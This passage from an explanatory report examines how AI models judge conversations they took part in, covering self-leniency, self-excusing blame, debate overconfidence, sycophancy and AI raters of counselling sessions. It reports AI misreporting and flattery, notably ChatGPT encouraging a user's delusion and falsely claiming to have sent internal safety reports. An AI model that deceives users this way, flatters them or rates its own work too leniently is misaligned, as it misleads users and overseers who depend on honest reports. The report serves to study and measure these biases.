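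Planted errors also differ from the ones models make themselves. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them again in a user message. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They could therefore have caught at least that share in their own replies, but they may have been unable to catch the rest wherever they appeared.

### What a new session can fix

The obvious remedy, which Khullar and colleagues recommend, is to move the conversation from the assistant turns into a quote in a user message and ask for the rating in a new session. This takes more computation than a follow-up question in the same session, because the judge has to process the whole transcript again instead of reusing earlier work. But for a support chat of forty messages, the extra computation should be small.

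In the bug-fixing task, moving the judgment from an assistant turn to a new session restored the AUROC from 0.89 or 0.92 to 0.99. The effect for a company's chatbot is harder to predict. A new session removes the judge's sense of having just written the replies, but it doesn't correct a mistaken belief such as the one about the refundable deposit. Tsui's figures for real errors are consistent with this, since showing a model its error from outside usually didn't help.

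*Cross-Context Review* found that reviewing in a new session worked significantly better than reviewing a second time in the same session, with F-scores of 28.6% and 21.7% (p = 0.004). The repeated review produced more false alarms and did not find more errors. This suggests that a company that doubts its chatbot's self-rating gains little by asking it to think again in the same conversation. However, the new-session and repeated reviews also differed in language, which may account for some of the difference. The experiment also did not establish that a new session beats a single review in the same session.

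The new-session reviewers in that experiment saw only the finished work, not the request behind it. As *When Does a Second Model Help?* points out, this means that both the session and the information available to reviewers changed. A separate group that worked in a new session and did see the request had an F-score of 23.8%, below the 27.1% of a single review in the original session. The gap may be due to chance, but this group is the closer match for a support conversation, because a judge can't assess the chatbot's replies without reading what the customer asked for.

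The new session should also contain only one conversation. If a company sends fifty transcripts to one judge in a row, the judge's earlier verdicts are again in its own assistant turns. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had 12 models make yes-or-no judgements about code, online comments and meals, either in a clean session or after a series of earlier judgements. After mostly "no" answers, the models were more likely to say "no", and likewise for "yes". The average change was about five percentage points, and roughly twice as large on items where a model was uncertain to begin with. About 7% of responses could not be classified, and the effect almost disappears under the least favourable assumption about them. Still, a separate session for each transcript is an easy precaution.

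Labels also affect ratings. Given the results of Chae and colleagues, a company that wants a neutral rating would do better to say nothing about who wrote the replies than to introduce the transcript as the work of another AI system.

### From single tasks to long conversations

In Khullar and colleagues' main experiments, a model produced one piece of work and then rated it. They did not test long exchanges, or what happens when software replaces parts of an old conversation with a summary. The phone company's chatbot has written about twenty replies, and the customer has responded to nearly all of them.

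A longer conversation could make the bias stronger, because it contains more of the model's own words. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations with chatbots and found that models rely too much on their earlier replies. In one case, a user asked for a program that grouped data using one method and later asked for a different method. The model copied a setting from the first program into the second, where it caused an error. When the first program was removed from the conversation, the model wrote correct code.

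The same study found that replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often maintained or improved the quality of new replies. If a company's software shortens conversations this way, the chatbot may have little of its original wording to recognise when it rates itself. This might weaken the bias, but the chatbot would also be rating its own summary, which may leave out its mistakes. Huang and colleagues measured the quality of replies, not of ratings, so this is only a conjecture.

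In Temkit's experiment, five earlier judgements had the same effect as fifty. If self-attribution works similarly, a chatbot may be about as biased after five replies as after fifty. But Temkit studied judgements of unrelated items, whereas the replies in a support conversation build on one another.

There is little direct evidence on long tasks. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes a pilot in which a model repeatedly changed a piece of work and decided whether to keep each change. When the model judged its own changes, it kept accepting ones that made the work worse and lost some of its early progress. A stronger judge caught some of these changes. The pilot had only three runs of each version and one main type of task, and nobody talked to the model while it worked.

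Conversations are also judged by vaguer criteria than code, which could change the size of the effect. Tests can show that a fix has failed, while a conversation can be accurate but curt, or friendly but unhelpful. Chae and colleagues found a larger label effect on story ideas, which suggests that vague criteria could leave more room for bias. However, the customer writes half the text in a support conversation, and their last message may affect the score more than anything the chatbot wrote.

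The short tasks therefore make it likely that a chatbot will be too lenient with a conversation that appears in its own assistant turns, but we can't tell from them by how many points. A company could measure this on its own data by having the chatbot rate 200 recent conversations twice, once in the original session and once as a quoted transcript in a new session, and calculating the average shift. The conversations should come from the model now in use, because an older model's conversations would make the test off-policy. If staff also score some of the conversations, the company can check whether the shift is larger for the ones that went badly.

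## Whether a model in the conversation sides with itself or with the user

Suppose a phone company's chatbot told a customer to ignore a charge, and she then had to pay a late fee. The chatbot may have misread her account, or she may have asked about the wrong bill. To rate this conversation, the chatbot has to decide how much of the failure was its own fault. It would blame her confusing question if it wanted to protect itself, or accept the blame because she is upset if it wanted to preserve the relationship.

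### Who gets the blame

In the early 1970s, Jones and Nisbett proposed that people explain their own behaviour by their circumstances but other people's behaviour by character, a difference called actor-observer asymmetry. For example, a man who arrives late blames the traffic, while the colleague who waited for him thinks he is careless.

The effect in people is much more limited than this suggests. Malle's 2006 meta-analysis of 173 studies found an average asymmetry close to zero. The asymmetry appeared when people explained bad events but reversed for good ones, which people credited to their own character more than observers did. This pattern looks more like self-serving bias than a general difference between taking part and watching.

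Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, looked for the asymmetry in AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks. They told GPT-5.1 to write accounts of 200 failures that left the cause open. In half of the accounts, an agent worked for a human user, and in the other half it carried out another agent's plan. Six models each judged every failure twice, once prompted as the agent reflecting on its own work and once as an outside auditor. Each time, the model had to blame either the agent or an external cause, such as a vague request.

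The table shows how often each model blamed the agent, calculated from the study's counts.

| Model | Human user: judging as agent | Human user: judging as auditor | Two agents: judging as agent | Two agents: judging as auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95% | 99% | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-5 | 73% | 94% | 43% | 56% |
| GPT-5 mini | 80% | 96% | 37% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85% | 96% | 39% | 62% |
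| QwQ-32B | 77% | 92% | 32% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55% | 80% | 35% | 61% |

Every model blamed the agent less often when it judged as the agent than when it judged as an auditor. GPT-5.1 blamed the agent as auditor but excused itself as the agent in 5% of the cases with a human user and 23% of those with two agents. Some of these changes are probably noise, because models sometimes changed their verdict in the opposite direction. With a human user, GPT-5.1 made five self-excusing changes and one opposite change, which could easily be chance. With two agents, it made 23 self-excusing changes and three opposite ones, which is very unlikely to be chance.

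The models also blamed the agent much more often when the other party was human. GPT-5.1 blamed it from both viewpoints in 94% of those cases, compared with 42% of the cases with two agents. Models may be reluctant to blame a user. But GPT-5.1 was at least as reluctant when it judged as an auditor, so a second model might well share the bias. The agent may also have been more at fault in the cases with a human user, but we can't tell because none of the failures has a known cause.

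The roles existed only in the prompt, so no model was judging work it had just done. Khullar and colleagues found that such off-policy tests can miss a model's leniency towards its own work. On the other hand, a model cast as the agent may just play a defensive employee. The test also contains only failures, so it can't distinguish actor-observer asymmetry from ordinary self-serving bias.

### Training a model to blame consistently

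Li and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to reach the same verdict in either role. They needed failures with a known cause, so they used questions about financial reports and databases. A first step fetched the evidence, and a second step worked out the answer. The second step was at fault for a wrong answer only if the first had fetched all the necessary evidence.

GPT-5.1 wrote example verdicts for training. Each began with the reaction its role would suggest, checked it against the evidence, and reached a conclusion. Every question had one example that began with a defensive agent's reaction and one that began with a critical reviewer's, and both had to reach the same conclusion. The small model learned from these examples and then practised, with rewards for following the format, naming the right cause and getting the right answer.

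On the financial questions, the trained model named the right cause 71.2% of the time, compared with 54.9% for the best of three other models. It excused itself in 5.4% of cases, while the others did so in 13.5% to 24.8%. On the database questions, it was also more accurate (61.4% against 55.6%), but it excused itself about as often as the best of the other models (10.2% against 10.4%).

The other models had no training on these questions, and their prompts told them to be a defensive executor or a critical observer, so some of their inconsistency may come from following instructions. The reward for naming the right cause seems to have mattered, since self-excusing rose to 16.8% and 27.2% on the two sets of questions when the researchers left it out.

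A company can use its records to make the same distinction, without training a model or asking the chatbot who was to blame. If the records show that the customer's account data never reached the chatbot, the wrong answer has an external cause. If the data arrived and the chatbot misread it, the chatbot is at fault.

### Debaters who both expect to win

In a debate, we can detect overconfidence without knowing who performed better. Only one side can win, so the two sides' chances must add up to 100%. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates between ten models on six policy questions. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each speech, the model privately stated its chance of winning.

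On average, each side's estimate of its own chance of winning rose from 72.9% after the opening speech to 83.3% after the closing one, so by the end the two sides' estimates added up to about 167%. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished with estimates of 75% or more.

The models may have rated themselves above their opponents, so Prasad and Nguyen also had each model debate a copy of itself. They told each model that its opponent was equally capable, but average confidence still rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When they told the models outright that the chance of winning was 50%, average confidence started at 50.0% and ended at 57.1%. Showing each side's estimates to the other made little difference.

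The timing of the estimates may explain part of this. A model gave its estimate after writing its own speech for the round but before reading its opponent's, so the estimate was always based on one more of its own speeches than of its opponent's. This doesn't justify the confidence, because the opponent was a copy of the model and could be expected to write an equally good speech. A model that has just argued one side as forcefully as it can may also keep favoring that side when it gives its estimate.

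People also overestimate their chances of winning debates. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average. But the students' estimates varied far more than the models' did, with a standard deviation of 35 points compared with 8. Some students evidently expected to lose, while the models were almost uniformly optimistic.

These debates are similar to having a participant rate a conversation, since each model judged its own performance in an exchange with another speaker. However, the models date from early 2025 or earlier, and they were trying to defeat the other speaker. A support chatbot is trying to help the customer, so it has more reason to concede.

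### When the user disagrees

Kim and Khashabi showed models a rival model's answer and its reasoning, either as a user's reply or side by side with their own answer. The models' own answers were right in about half of the pairs.

The table shows how often each model chose the rival answer. The last two columns cover only the pairs where the model's own answer was right, so choosing the rival answer was a mistake.

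| Model | All pairs: user's reply | All pairs: side by side | Own answer right: user's reply | Own answer right: side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.0% | 56.5% | 80.3% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77.9% | 53.4% | 66.7% | 35.5% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 74.6% | 66.1% | 66.5% | 56.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65.1% | 40.6% | 49.6% | 25.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.6% | 46.1% | 26.8% | 35.7% |
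| DeepSeek V3 | 36.5% | 31.7% | 27.5% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.2% | 26.5% | 23.5% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 34.4% | 28.0% | 20.8% | 16.3% |
| Average | 56.1% | 43.6% | 45.2% | 31.1% |

Seven of the eight models gave way more often to a user, while GPT-4o mini gave way less often to a user. For DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1 mini, two of the seven, the difference over all pairs could be due to chance.

When the rival answer came from a user, models gave way more often, but this didn't mainly correct mistakes. They abandoned right answers about 14 percentage points more often and wrong answers about 11 points more often, so they became easier to persuade without becoming better at telling which answer was right.

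This experiment comes close to testing which of the two biases is stronger. In the conversation, the model's own answer appeared in an earlier assistant turn, the arrangement in which Khullar and colleagues found models too lenient with their own work. If that leniency were the stronger influence, models should have defended their answers more in conversation than when the answers were presented side by side, but most defended them less.

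But other explanations are possible. The user's reply came last, and a model may give more weight to what it has just read. In experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma overreacted even to another model's advice.

How often models switched answers depended heavily on how the user worded the challenge. When the user wrote only "The answer should be C", with no reasons, models switched 84.5% of the time and gave up 75.7% of their right answers. When a more formal message asked them to assess the same bare answer, they switched 24.1% of the time. Some of the switching may be obedience, since a model may read "should be" as an instruction. But customers also write ambiguous sentences like "That charge should be refunded", which could be a claim about the bill or an instruction to refund it.

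### Knowing the user, and persistence

Many chatbots also keep a profile of the user, and *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* examined how such a profile affects their advice. Thirty-eight students in the United States used a chatbot for two weeks and sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. Other Reddit users had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done something wrong.

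When the models had no information about the user, their rates of sycophantic replies ranged from 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73% for GPT-4.1 Mini. The table shows how each rate changed, in percentage points, when the model received the student's conversations or a profile drawn from them.

| Model | Past conversations | Profile of the user |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2 | +33 |
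| GPT-4.1 Mini | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | no significant change | no significant change |

The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may explain why it usually had the larger effect. Past conversations can also have an effect even when they contain no information about the user, since Gemini's rate rose by 9 points when the researchers gave the model unrelated conversations that didn't mention the student. The quality of a conversation shouldn't depend on the customer's hobbies, so a company that stores customer profiles could leave them out when it asks for a rating.

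A model can also give in to a persistent user. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in Brazilian Portuguese on 38 mostly contested topics. Another model played a user who agreed with a claim, disagreed with it or was undecided. This user either kept asking for the tested model's opinion or argued a position without asking. After five turns, a judge model read the transcript and decided which side the tested model had ended up on. The researchers called a model sycophantic on a topic if it sided with both the user who agreed and the user who disagreed.

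The median model was sycophantic on 50.0% of topics when users asked for its opinion and 78.9% when they argued. The second rate is about 1.6 times the first, although the researchers describe the increase as two to three times. The models differed widely when users argued. Llama 4 Maverick was sycophantic on 94.7% of topics, Kimi K2 on 23.7% and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 7.9%.

The researchers also had the judge classify every reply in a sample of the conversations. When users asked for an opinion, the share of replies that took the user's side rose from 22% in the first turn to 71% in the fifth. When users argued, it rose from 41% to 78%.

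Only part of this rise is deference. A model that stays neutral scores zero, while a model with a fixed opinion scores 50% without deferring to either of two opposing users, because it already agrees with one of them. Many models began neutral and then took a side under pressure, which raises the score whichever side they take. Even when users were undecided and kept asking, models gave an opinion in 96% of conversations by the fourth turn.

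A milder challenge can also move a model toward the user's side. Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Sweet Talkers*, gave 2,400 prompts about romantic relationships to GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and followed each reply with a short question such as "Are you sure?" In their second replies, the models were more likely to accept the user's premises and approve of the user's conduct, though the rise in approval was much smaller for Gemini.

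### Can outside judges see a model give way?

Nogueira and colleagues had four models judge the same 300 conversations. Any two gave the same verdict in 78% to 90% of cases. All four agreed in 70.3%, and at least three agreed in 91.3%. Grok 4.2 differed most from the others, probably because it called more replies neutral.

The verdicts are reasonably consistent for a judgement about which side a chatbot took, but that doesn't prove they're accurate. The researchers didn't compare them with human verdicts, and models that share a blind spot will agree on a wrong verdict.

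More of the uncertainty came from the conversations than from the judge. When the researchers ran the same conversation twice with the same settings, the verdicts matched only 79.1% of the time. A company that wants to know how its chatbot handles an insistent customer therefore needs to test several conversations of each kind.

### Why training could favour the user

Models may learn some of this deference from people's approval. In a common training method, people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices. A standard formula is

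probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Suppose people choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. The reward model then learns to score the agreeable answer higher by ln(0.60/0.40), or about 0.41. Because the chatbot's training favours answers with higher scores, it may learn to give the agreeable answer nearly every time, rather than 60% of the time, if nothing counteracts this.

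People seem to prefer sycophantic answers. Sharma and colleagues (2024), as reported by Choi and colleagues, found that human raters and models trained on their choices frequently preferred such answers to truthful corrections. More recently, Cheng and her team compared 11 models with people on personal dilemmas and accounts of harmful conduct (Stanford, 2026). Every model affirmed the user's position more often than people did. The difference averaged 49%, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, which also reports that people like what such chatbots tell them.

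An April 2025 update to ChatGPT added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a passage that Willison quotes on his blog, OpenAI says this signal is often useful, but acknowledges that it and other changes may together have made the model more sycophantic.

A thumbs-up is a participant rating, and like the Norwegian adolescents' alliance ratings, it may reflect satisfaction more than results. A customer who believes the chatbot's wrong explanation of a deposit has no reason to give a thumbs-down, and if she gives a thumbs-up, training on it rewards the mistake.

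A model trained this way might also rate a conversation by how satisfied the user was. This is a conjecture, because the training rewards replies to users, and scoring a conversation is a different task. The low rates of sycophancy in Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 suggest that developers can avoid much of it anyway.

### Allan Brooks and ChatGPT

In 2025, Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner with no history of mental illness, became convinced that he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. ChatGPT encouraged this belief for about three weeks, in a conversation that lasted more than 300 hours. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes the case, drawing on the New York Times and an interview with Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the full transcript.

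Brooks repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether the discovery was real. One of his questions began "You're not just hyping me up, right". Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, in a summary for a psychiatry podcast, report that ChatGPT reassured him more than fifty times. A bias toward itself or toward the user could explain the reassurance, since ChatGPT had been endorsing the formula for days or weeks and Brooks plainly hoped it was real.

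ChatGPT's replies after Brooks changed his mind are more informative. With help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini, he realised that the discovery was a delusion, and he confronted ChatGPT. It agreed with him rather than defending its earlier replies, as a self-serving judge would have, and said it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". It later claimed that "multiple critical flags have been submitted from within this session". According to Futurism, Brooks had demanded that it report itself and prove it had done so.

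ChatGPT had invented the reports, since it had no way to send them. Its verdict on the conversation had gone from reassurance to alarm when Brooks's did, as we would expect from a judge that tries to preserve its relationship with the user. A fair judge might have changed its verdict too, since Brooks now had good reasons for his doubts, but it would not have invented the reports. They gave an angry user what he was asking for and made the chatbot look responsible.

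Adler could see from the transcript that ChatGPT had encouraged the delusion, although he already knew how the story ended. But an outside reader sometimes needs the company's records as well, and Adler could not tell from the transcript alone whether the reports ChatGPT claimed to have made existed. He had worked at OpenAI for four years and believed that ChatGPT could not make such reports, but its claims were so insistent that he began to doubt himself. He asked OpenAI, which confirmed that the claims were false.

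Outside judgement also has to reach someone who will act on it. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI already had classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, which could have detected that ChatGPT was validating Brooks too much. The classifiers' output was not connected to the rest of the company's safety process. Brooks also sent OpenAI's support staff excerpts from the conversation, but received mostly generic replies, including advice on personalisation settings.

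Brooks's case doesn't show that Gemini is a better judge than ChatGPT. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reports on a later test in which Gemini and Grok encouraged a simulated user's delusions, while Claude and a newer version of ChatGPT pushed back. The versions may differ, but Gemini's position in the conversation also differed, since it had not spent weeks agreeing with Brooks when he asked for its opinion.

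The case dates from 2025, and OpenAI told Nolan that it had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. But similar complaints have continued. Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026) reports on a lawsuit filed in July 2026, in which another user alleges that ChatGPT persisted even after he said he was worried that he was delusional.

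### From agreeable answers to biased ratings

Most of this evidence concerns what models say to users, not how they rate conversations. Suppose the phone company's chatbot gives in to a customer who insists that a correct charge is a mistake, then later gives that conversation a 9 because the customer left happy. The chatbot's answer is sycophantic, and its rating is a separate case of bias.

A model could give sycophantic answers and still be a fair judge. The models that Li, Menon and colleagues tested on Reddit posts could evidently identify a fault when they weren't speaking to the person responsible. That doesn't show whether they would identify it when asked to rate their own conversation with that person.

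The experiments described so far offer little direct evidence on whether a model sides with itself or with the user. Kim and Khashabi counted changed answers to exam questions, and Nogueira and colleagues used outside models as judges. Li, Wu and colleagues asked models to judge whole interactions, but the interactions were invented. Prasad and Nguyen's debaters rated their own performance, but no user took part in the debates.

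Choi and colleagues had models score replies, including their own, for sycophancy. GPT-5 Mini's scores were closer to the human scores on its own replies than on Gemini 3 Flash's. The paper interprets this as self-preference, but closer agreement with people is a sign of accuracy, not leniency. Gemini 3 Flash overestimated how often replies accepted the user's premises. On a scale from 0 to 1, its scores exceeded the human scores by about 0.3 for its own replies and about 0.2 for GPT-5 Mini's. It was harsher on itself on this measure, but it was scoring single replies, not a conversation it was still part of.

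The idea that models skew their ratings to preserve their relationship with the user is therefore mostly an inference from how they answer users, though a plausible one. A company could test it directly by making two copies of each conversation that differ only in the customer's last message, which is pleased in one and annoyed in the other. The chatbot would rate both copies in the original session, then again as quoted transcripts in a new session. The results might look like this invented example.

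| Customer's last message | Original session | New session |
|---|---|---|
| Pleased | 9 | 7 |
| Annoyed | 4 | 5 |
| Average | 6.5 | 6 |

Some difference between the rows is reasonable, because a customer's reaction is evidence about how well the conversation went. The difference is 2 points in the new session and 5 in the original. The extra 3 points measure how much more the customer's mood influences the chatbot when it is still in the conversation. The averages measure the chatbot's leniency towards its own work, which is only half a point here.

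In this example, the chatbot is far too generous when a customer leaves happy with a wrong answer, and too harsh when a customer is angry about a right one. A company that looked only at the averages would conclude that its chatbot was nearly unbiased.

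## What outside raters see and miss in counselling conversations

The test with pleased and annoyed customers treats the new-session score as the fairer one, which is justified only if a rater can judge a conversation well from its transcript alone. Counselling is a good place to check this because clients, counsellors and trained observers have long rated counselling conversations, and researchers have now had language models rate them too.

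### Agreement with observers

*Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (Chen, Swartz and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model, to rate transcripts of real therapy. To assess rapport, the model answered four bond questions from the observer form of the Working Alliance Inventory. To assess empathy, it rated single remarks by the therapist for warmth (emotional reaction), attempts to put the client's feelings into words (interpretation), questions about those feelings (exploration), and restatements of what the client had said (reflection).

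University students with some background in psychology trained for the task, then rated a sample of the same material. Six students rated each excerpt for rapport, and three rated each remark for empathy. The table shows the intraclass correlations.

| Quality | Students with each other | Model with students |
|---|---|---|
| Rapport | .72 | .81 |
| Exploration | .83 | .73 |
| Interpretation | .76 | .75 |
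| Reflection | .65 | .66 |
| Emotional reaction | .63 | .60 |

The study also covered clients' emotions and how much they disclosed about themselves, and agreement between models and students stayed between .60 and .81 throughout. These figures describe averaged ratings, which are more dependable than one person's. The ordinary correlation between the model's rapport scores and the students' was .68. When the researchers gave the same prompts to six models from three companies, average agreement with the students varied little, from .71 to .80.

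Students are not clinicians, and Chen and colleagues warn against reading their results as agreement with expert judgement. In *Understanding the Therapeutic Relationship between Counselors and Clients in Online Text-based Counseling*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2024) had three trained experts rate 79 sessions from a Chinese counselling platform. GPT-4's scores correlated with the experts' at .49 on goals, .54 on tasks and .47 on the bond.

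GPT-4 agreed more closely with the experts when it had detailed instructions. Its average correlation with them was .39 when it saw only the questions. This rose to .50 when the researchers described what each score should look like in a text conversation and made the model cite evidence before scoring. The instructions also told raters to start from a neutral 3 out of 5 and move up or down, so that an ordinary session would not get a high score by default.

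### Agreement with the client

A model can match observers closely and still be a poor guide to how the client felt. In the meta-analysis by Roest and colleagues, observers' alliance ratings correlated .43 with those of young clients, so a model that copied the observers perfectly would also reach only .43. If a model's scores correlate .68 with observers' and the model picks up nothing about the client that observers miss, its expected correlation with clients is .68 × .43, or about .29.

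This may explain why, in the study of therapy transcripts, the model's rapport scores for one session had no relation to how much clients disclosed in the next. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model measured what an observer would see, while disclosure depends on how safe the client feels. Alternatively, rapport may have little effect on disclosure from one session to the next, whoever rates it. The transcripts didn't include clients' ratings, so Chen and colleagues couldn't test one explanation against the other.

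Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, made the client's own rating the target. They used 793 text-based sessions between professional counsellors and 82 real clients, from the same research programme as the 79 sessions that experts had rated. After each session, the client filled in the 12-item alliance questionnaire, answering each item from 1 to 5. The counsellor usually filled in a matching form.

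The researchers trained CARE, a version of the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, to predict each of the client's answers and give a reason for it. For the training data, GPT-4o drafted an explanation of every answer and counselling experts corrected the drafts. The researchers tested CARE only on clients whose sessions were not in the training data.

The table shows how each rater's scores correlated with the clients'. The number in brackets is the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference from the clients' scores, so lower is better. The last row is calculated from the spread of the clients' scores.

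| Rater | Goals | Tasks | Bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counsellor | .30 (1.36) | .30 (1.61) | .22 (1.24) |
| GPT-4o, without special training | .43 (2.03) | .48 (1.62) | .37 (0.97) |
| CARE | .52 (1.00) | .50 (1.05) | .46 (0.70) |
| The average client score for every session | none (1.04) | none (1.12) | none (0.86) |

On this evidence, a model that reads the transcript can match clients' rankings of sessions more closely than the counsellor who was there. Training on clients' scores accounts for most of CARE's advantage over the untrained Llama model, which scored only .24 on goals and .26 on the bond. The written reasons added slightly to that advantage.

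Guessing the average score for every session would have come closer to the clients' scores than counsellors or GPT-4o did. The bond was the only measure on which CARE clearly did better than that guess. CARE could help a supervisor choose which sessions to read, but its prediction of a particular client's answer, such as a 4, is not very reliable.

The comparison with counsellors is also somewhat unfair to them. The counsellors gave their own view of the relationship, whereas the models had to answer as the client, using a prompt that described the transcript as a conversation "between you as a client and your counselor". Counsellors asked to guess their clients' answers might have come closer. Some counsellors also tend to score higher than others, which probably lowered their correlation because it pools all the counsellors, whereas a single model has only one such tendency.

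CARE's worst errors show that a client's view of counselling can be hard to judge from a transcript. In one session the client did not appear for ten minutes, apologised for having fallen asleep, and thanked the counsellor for waiting. CARE treated the courtesy as a sign of mutual respect and predicted a bond score of 4.25, but the client gave 1.25. Another client said early on that counselling had helped him feel a bit better, then drifted into answers like "I guess so". CARE predicted a task score of 4, but the client gave 1.

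In both cases the text showed evidence of trouble in what the client did, but the model gave more weight to what the client said. A support chatbot's judge could make the same mistake with a customer who writes "ok thanks" and stops replying.

A phone company could copy the method by training a judge on the conversations that have customer surveys and applying it to the rest. But customers who answer surveys may differ from those who don't, and the judge would learn only from those who answer.

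### One model in three roles

CARE's developers could check its answers against those of real clients, but Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) could not do this in *Ψ-ARENA* because their clients were simulated. Eight models each counselled 100 clients for 25 rounds. GPT-4o played every client and then rated each session three times, as the client, as a supervisor and as the counsellor.

For the counsellor's rating, the prompt gave GPT-4o the transcript and told it that it had just finished the conversation. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had done the counselling, the "self-assessment" was therefore GPT-4o's opinion of Claude. The client's rating was hardly closer to a real participant's. GPT-4o had played the client using a profile of the client's background and distress, but the rating prompt contained only the questionnaire and the transcript, so GPT-4o had no more information when rating as the client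 than when rating as the supervisor.

Zhu and colleagues report that the client's ratings were consistently the highest and the supervisor's the strictest, with the counsellor's in between. This ranking compares how often sessions passed, but the pass marks differed, at about 66% of the maximum score for the client's questionnaire, 75% for the supervisor's and 78% for the counsellor's. The order also did not always hold. When instructed to act as a professional counsellor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 77% of its sessions on the counsellor's questionnaire and 72% on the client's.

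The questions also differed. The client's form includes a question about whether the counsellor has a good sense of humour, and the counsellor's form includes one about whether the session ended with a review. To find out whether the role a model plays changes its judgement, researchers would have to ask it the same questions in every role.

Two psychology graduate students also ranked 30 of the conversations, from four of the models. Their order was broadly similar to GPT-4o's, especially on the client's questionnaire. But they too had only read the transcripts, so the similarity shows that GPT-4o judges a session much as other outsiders do, and can't show whether its judgments reflect what being the client or the counsellor is like.

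### How well experts agree

Human observers have served as the standard so far, but *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that any single observer can. Fifteen counselling experts, most with at least ten years of experience, rated 18 Japanese-language sessions in which AI models played both counsellor and client. Between 8 and 10 experts rated each session, without knowing which model had done the counselling.

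The experts scored empathy, partnership, overall quality and two motivational interviewing skills. One is drawing out the client's own reasons for change. The other, softening sustain talk, is responding to a client's arguments against change without strengthening them. The intraclass correlation for a single expert was between .20 and .26 on four of the five scales. It was .03 for softening sustain talk, so a single expert's score on that scale was close to useless.

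Averaging several experts helps, because their individual errors partly cancel while whatever they agree on remains. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters when a single rater has reliability r:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For nine raters with a single-rater reliability of .25, this is

9 × 0.25 / (1 + 8 × 0.25) = 2.25 / 3 = 0.75

The average of nine experts' ratings can therefore be fairly reliable even when the experts agree only weakly. Reaching a reliability of .90 would take 27 experts. For softening sustain talk, where r is .03, reaching even .75 would take 97.

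The formula can also estimate a single rater's reliability from a panel's. The six students who rated rapport for Chen and colleagues had a joint reliability of .72, which implies about .30 for each student. The students' agreement looks much better than the counselling experts' mainly because .72 is the reliability of their averaged ratings. Kiuchi and colleagues report average reliabilities of .79 to .84 for the four better scales, but those figures apply to a panel of all 15 experts. Typically nine experts rated a session, and for nine the formula gives .69 to .76.

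Unreliable expert ratings also make a good AI judge look worse than it is. A judge that always gave the average score of an endless panel of such experts could correlate only about √.25, or .50, with one expert and about √.75, or .87, with the average of nine. If a company checks its judge against one supervisor and finds a correlation of .4, the supervisor's ratings may be less accurate than the judge's.

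These experts may have agreed less than observers usually do. They had not practised using the scales together, whereas formal coders of motivational interviewing train for about 40 hours. The 18 sessions were also fairly similar, which lowers intraclass correlations. *TherapyGym* (2026), a framework for evaluating therapy chatbots, cites a reliability of .59 from the original study of a standard cognitive therapy scale. If that figure is for a single rater, the average of two raters' scores would have a reliability of .74.

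The formula assumes that the raters are equally good and that their errors are independent. Adding more raters doesn't remove an error they all share, so it makes little sense to count repeated runs of one model as a panel.

### High marks for polite, orderly sessions

Kiuchi and colleagues had four model judges, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, score each of the same 18 sessions three times. The counsellors were much older models. GPT-4-turbo led six sessions with a one-line instruction to be supportive and encouraging. It led another six with a structured prompt that required two reflections before each question and set the question order. Claude 3 Opus led the last six with the structured prompt and played all the clients.

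The table shows the average scores for overall quality, from 1 to 5.

| Rater | GPT-4-turbo, one-line prompt | GPT-4-turbo, structured prompt | Claude 3 Opus, structured prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2.39 | 3.22 | 3.25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.61 | 4.14 | 4.69 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.72 | 4.92 | 5.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.03 | 3.97 | 4.36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.44 | 3.97 | 4.53 |

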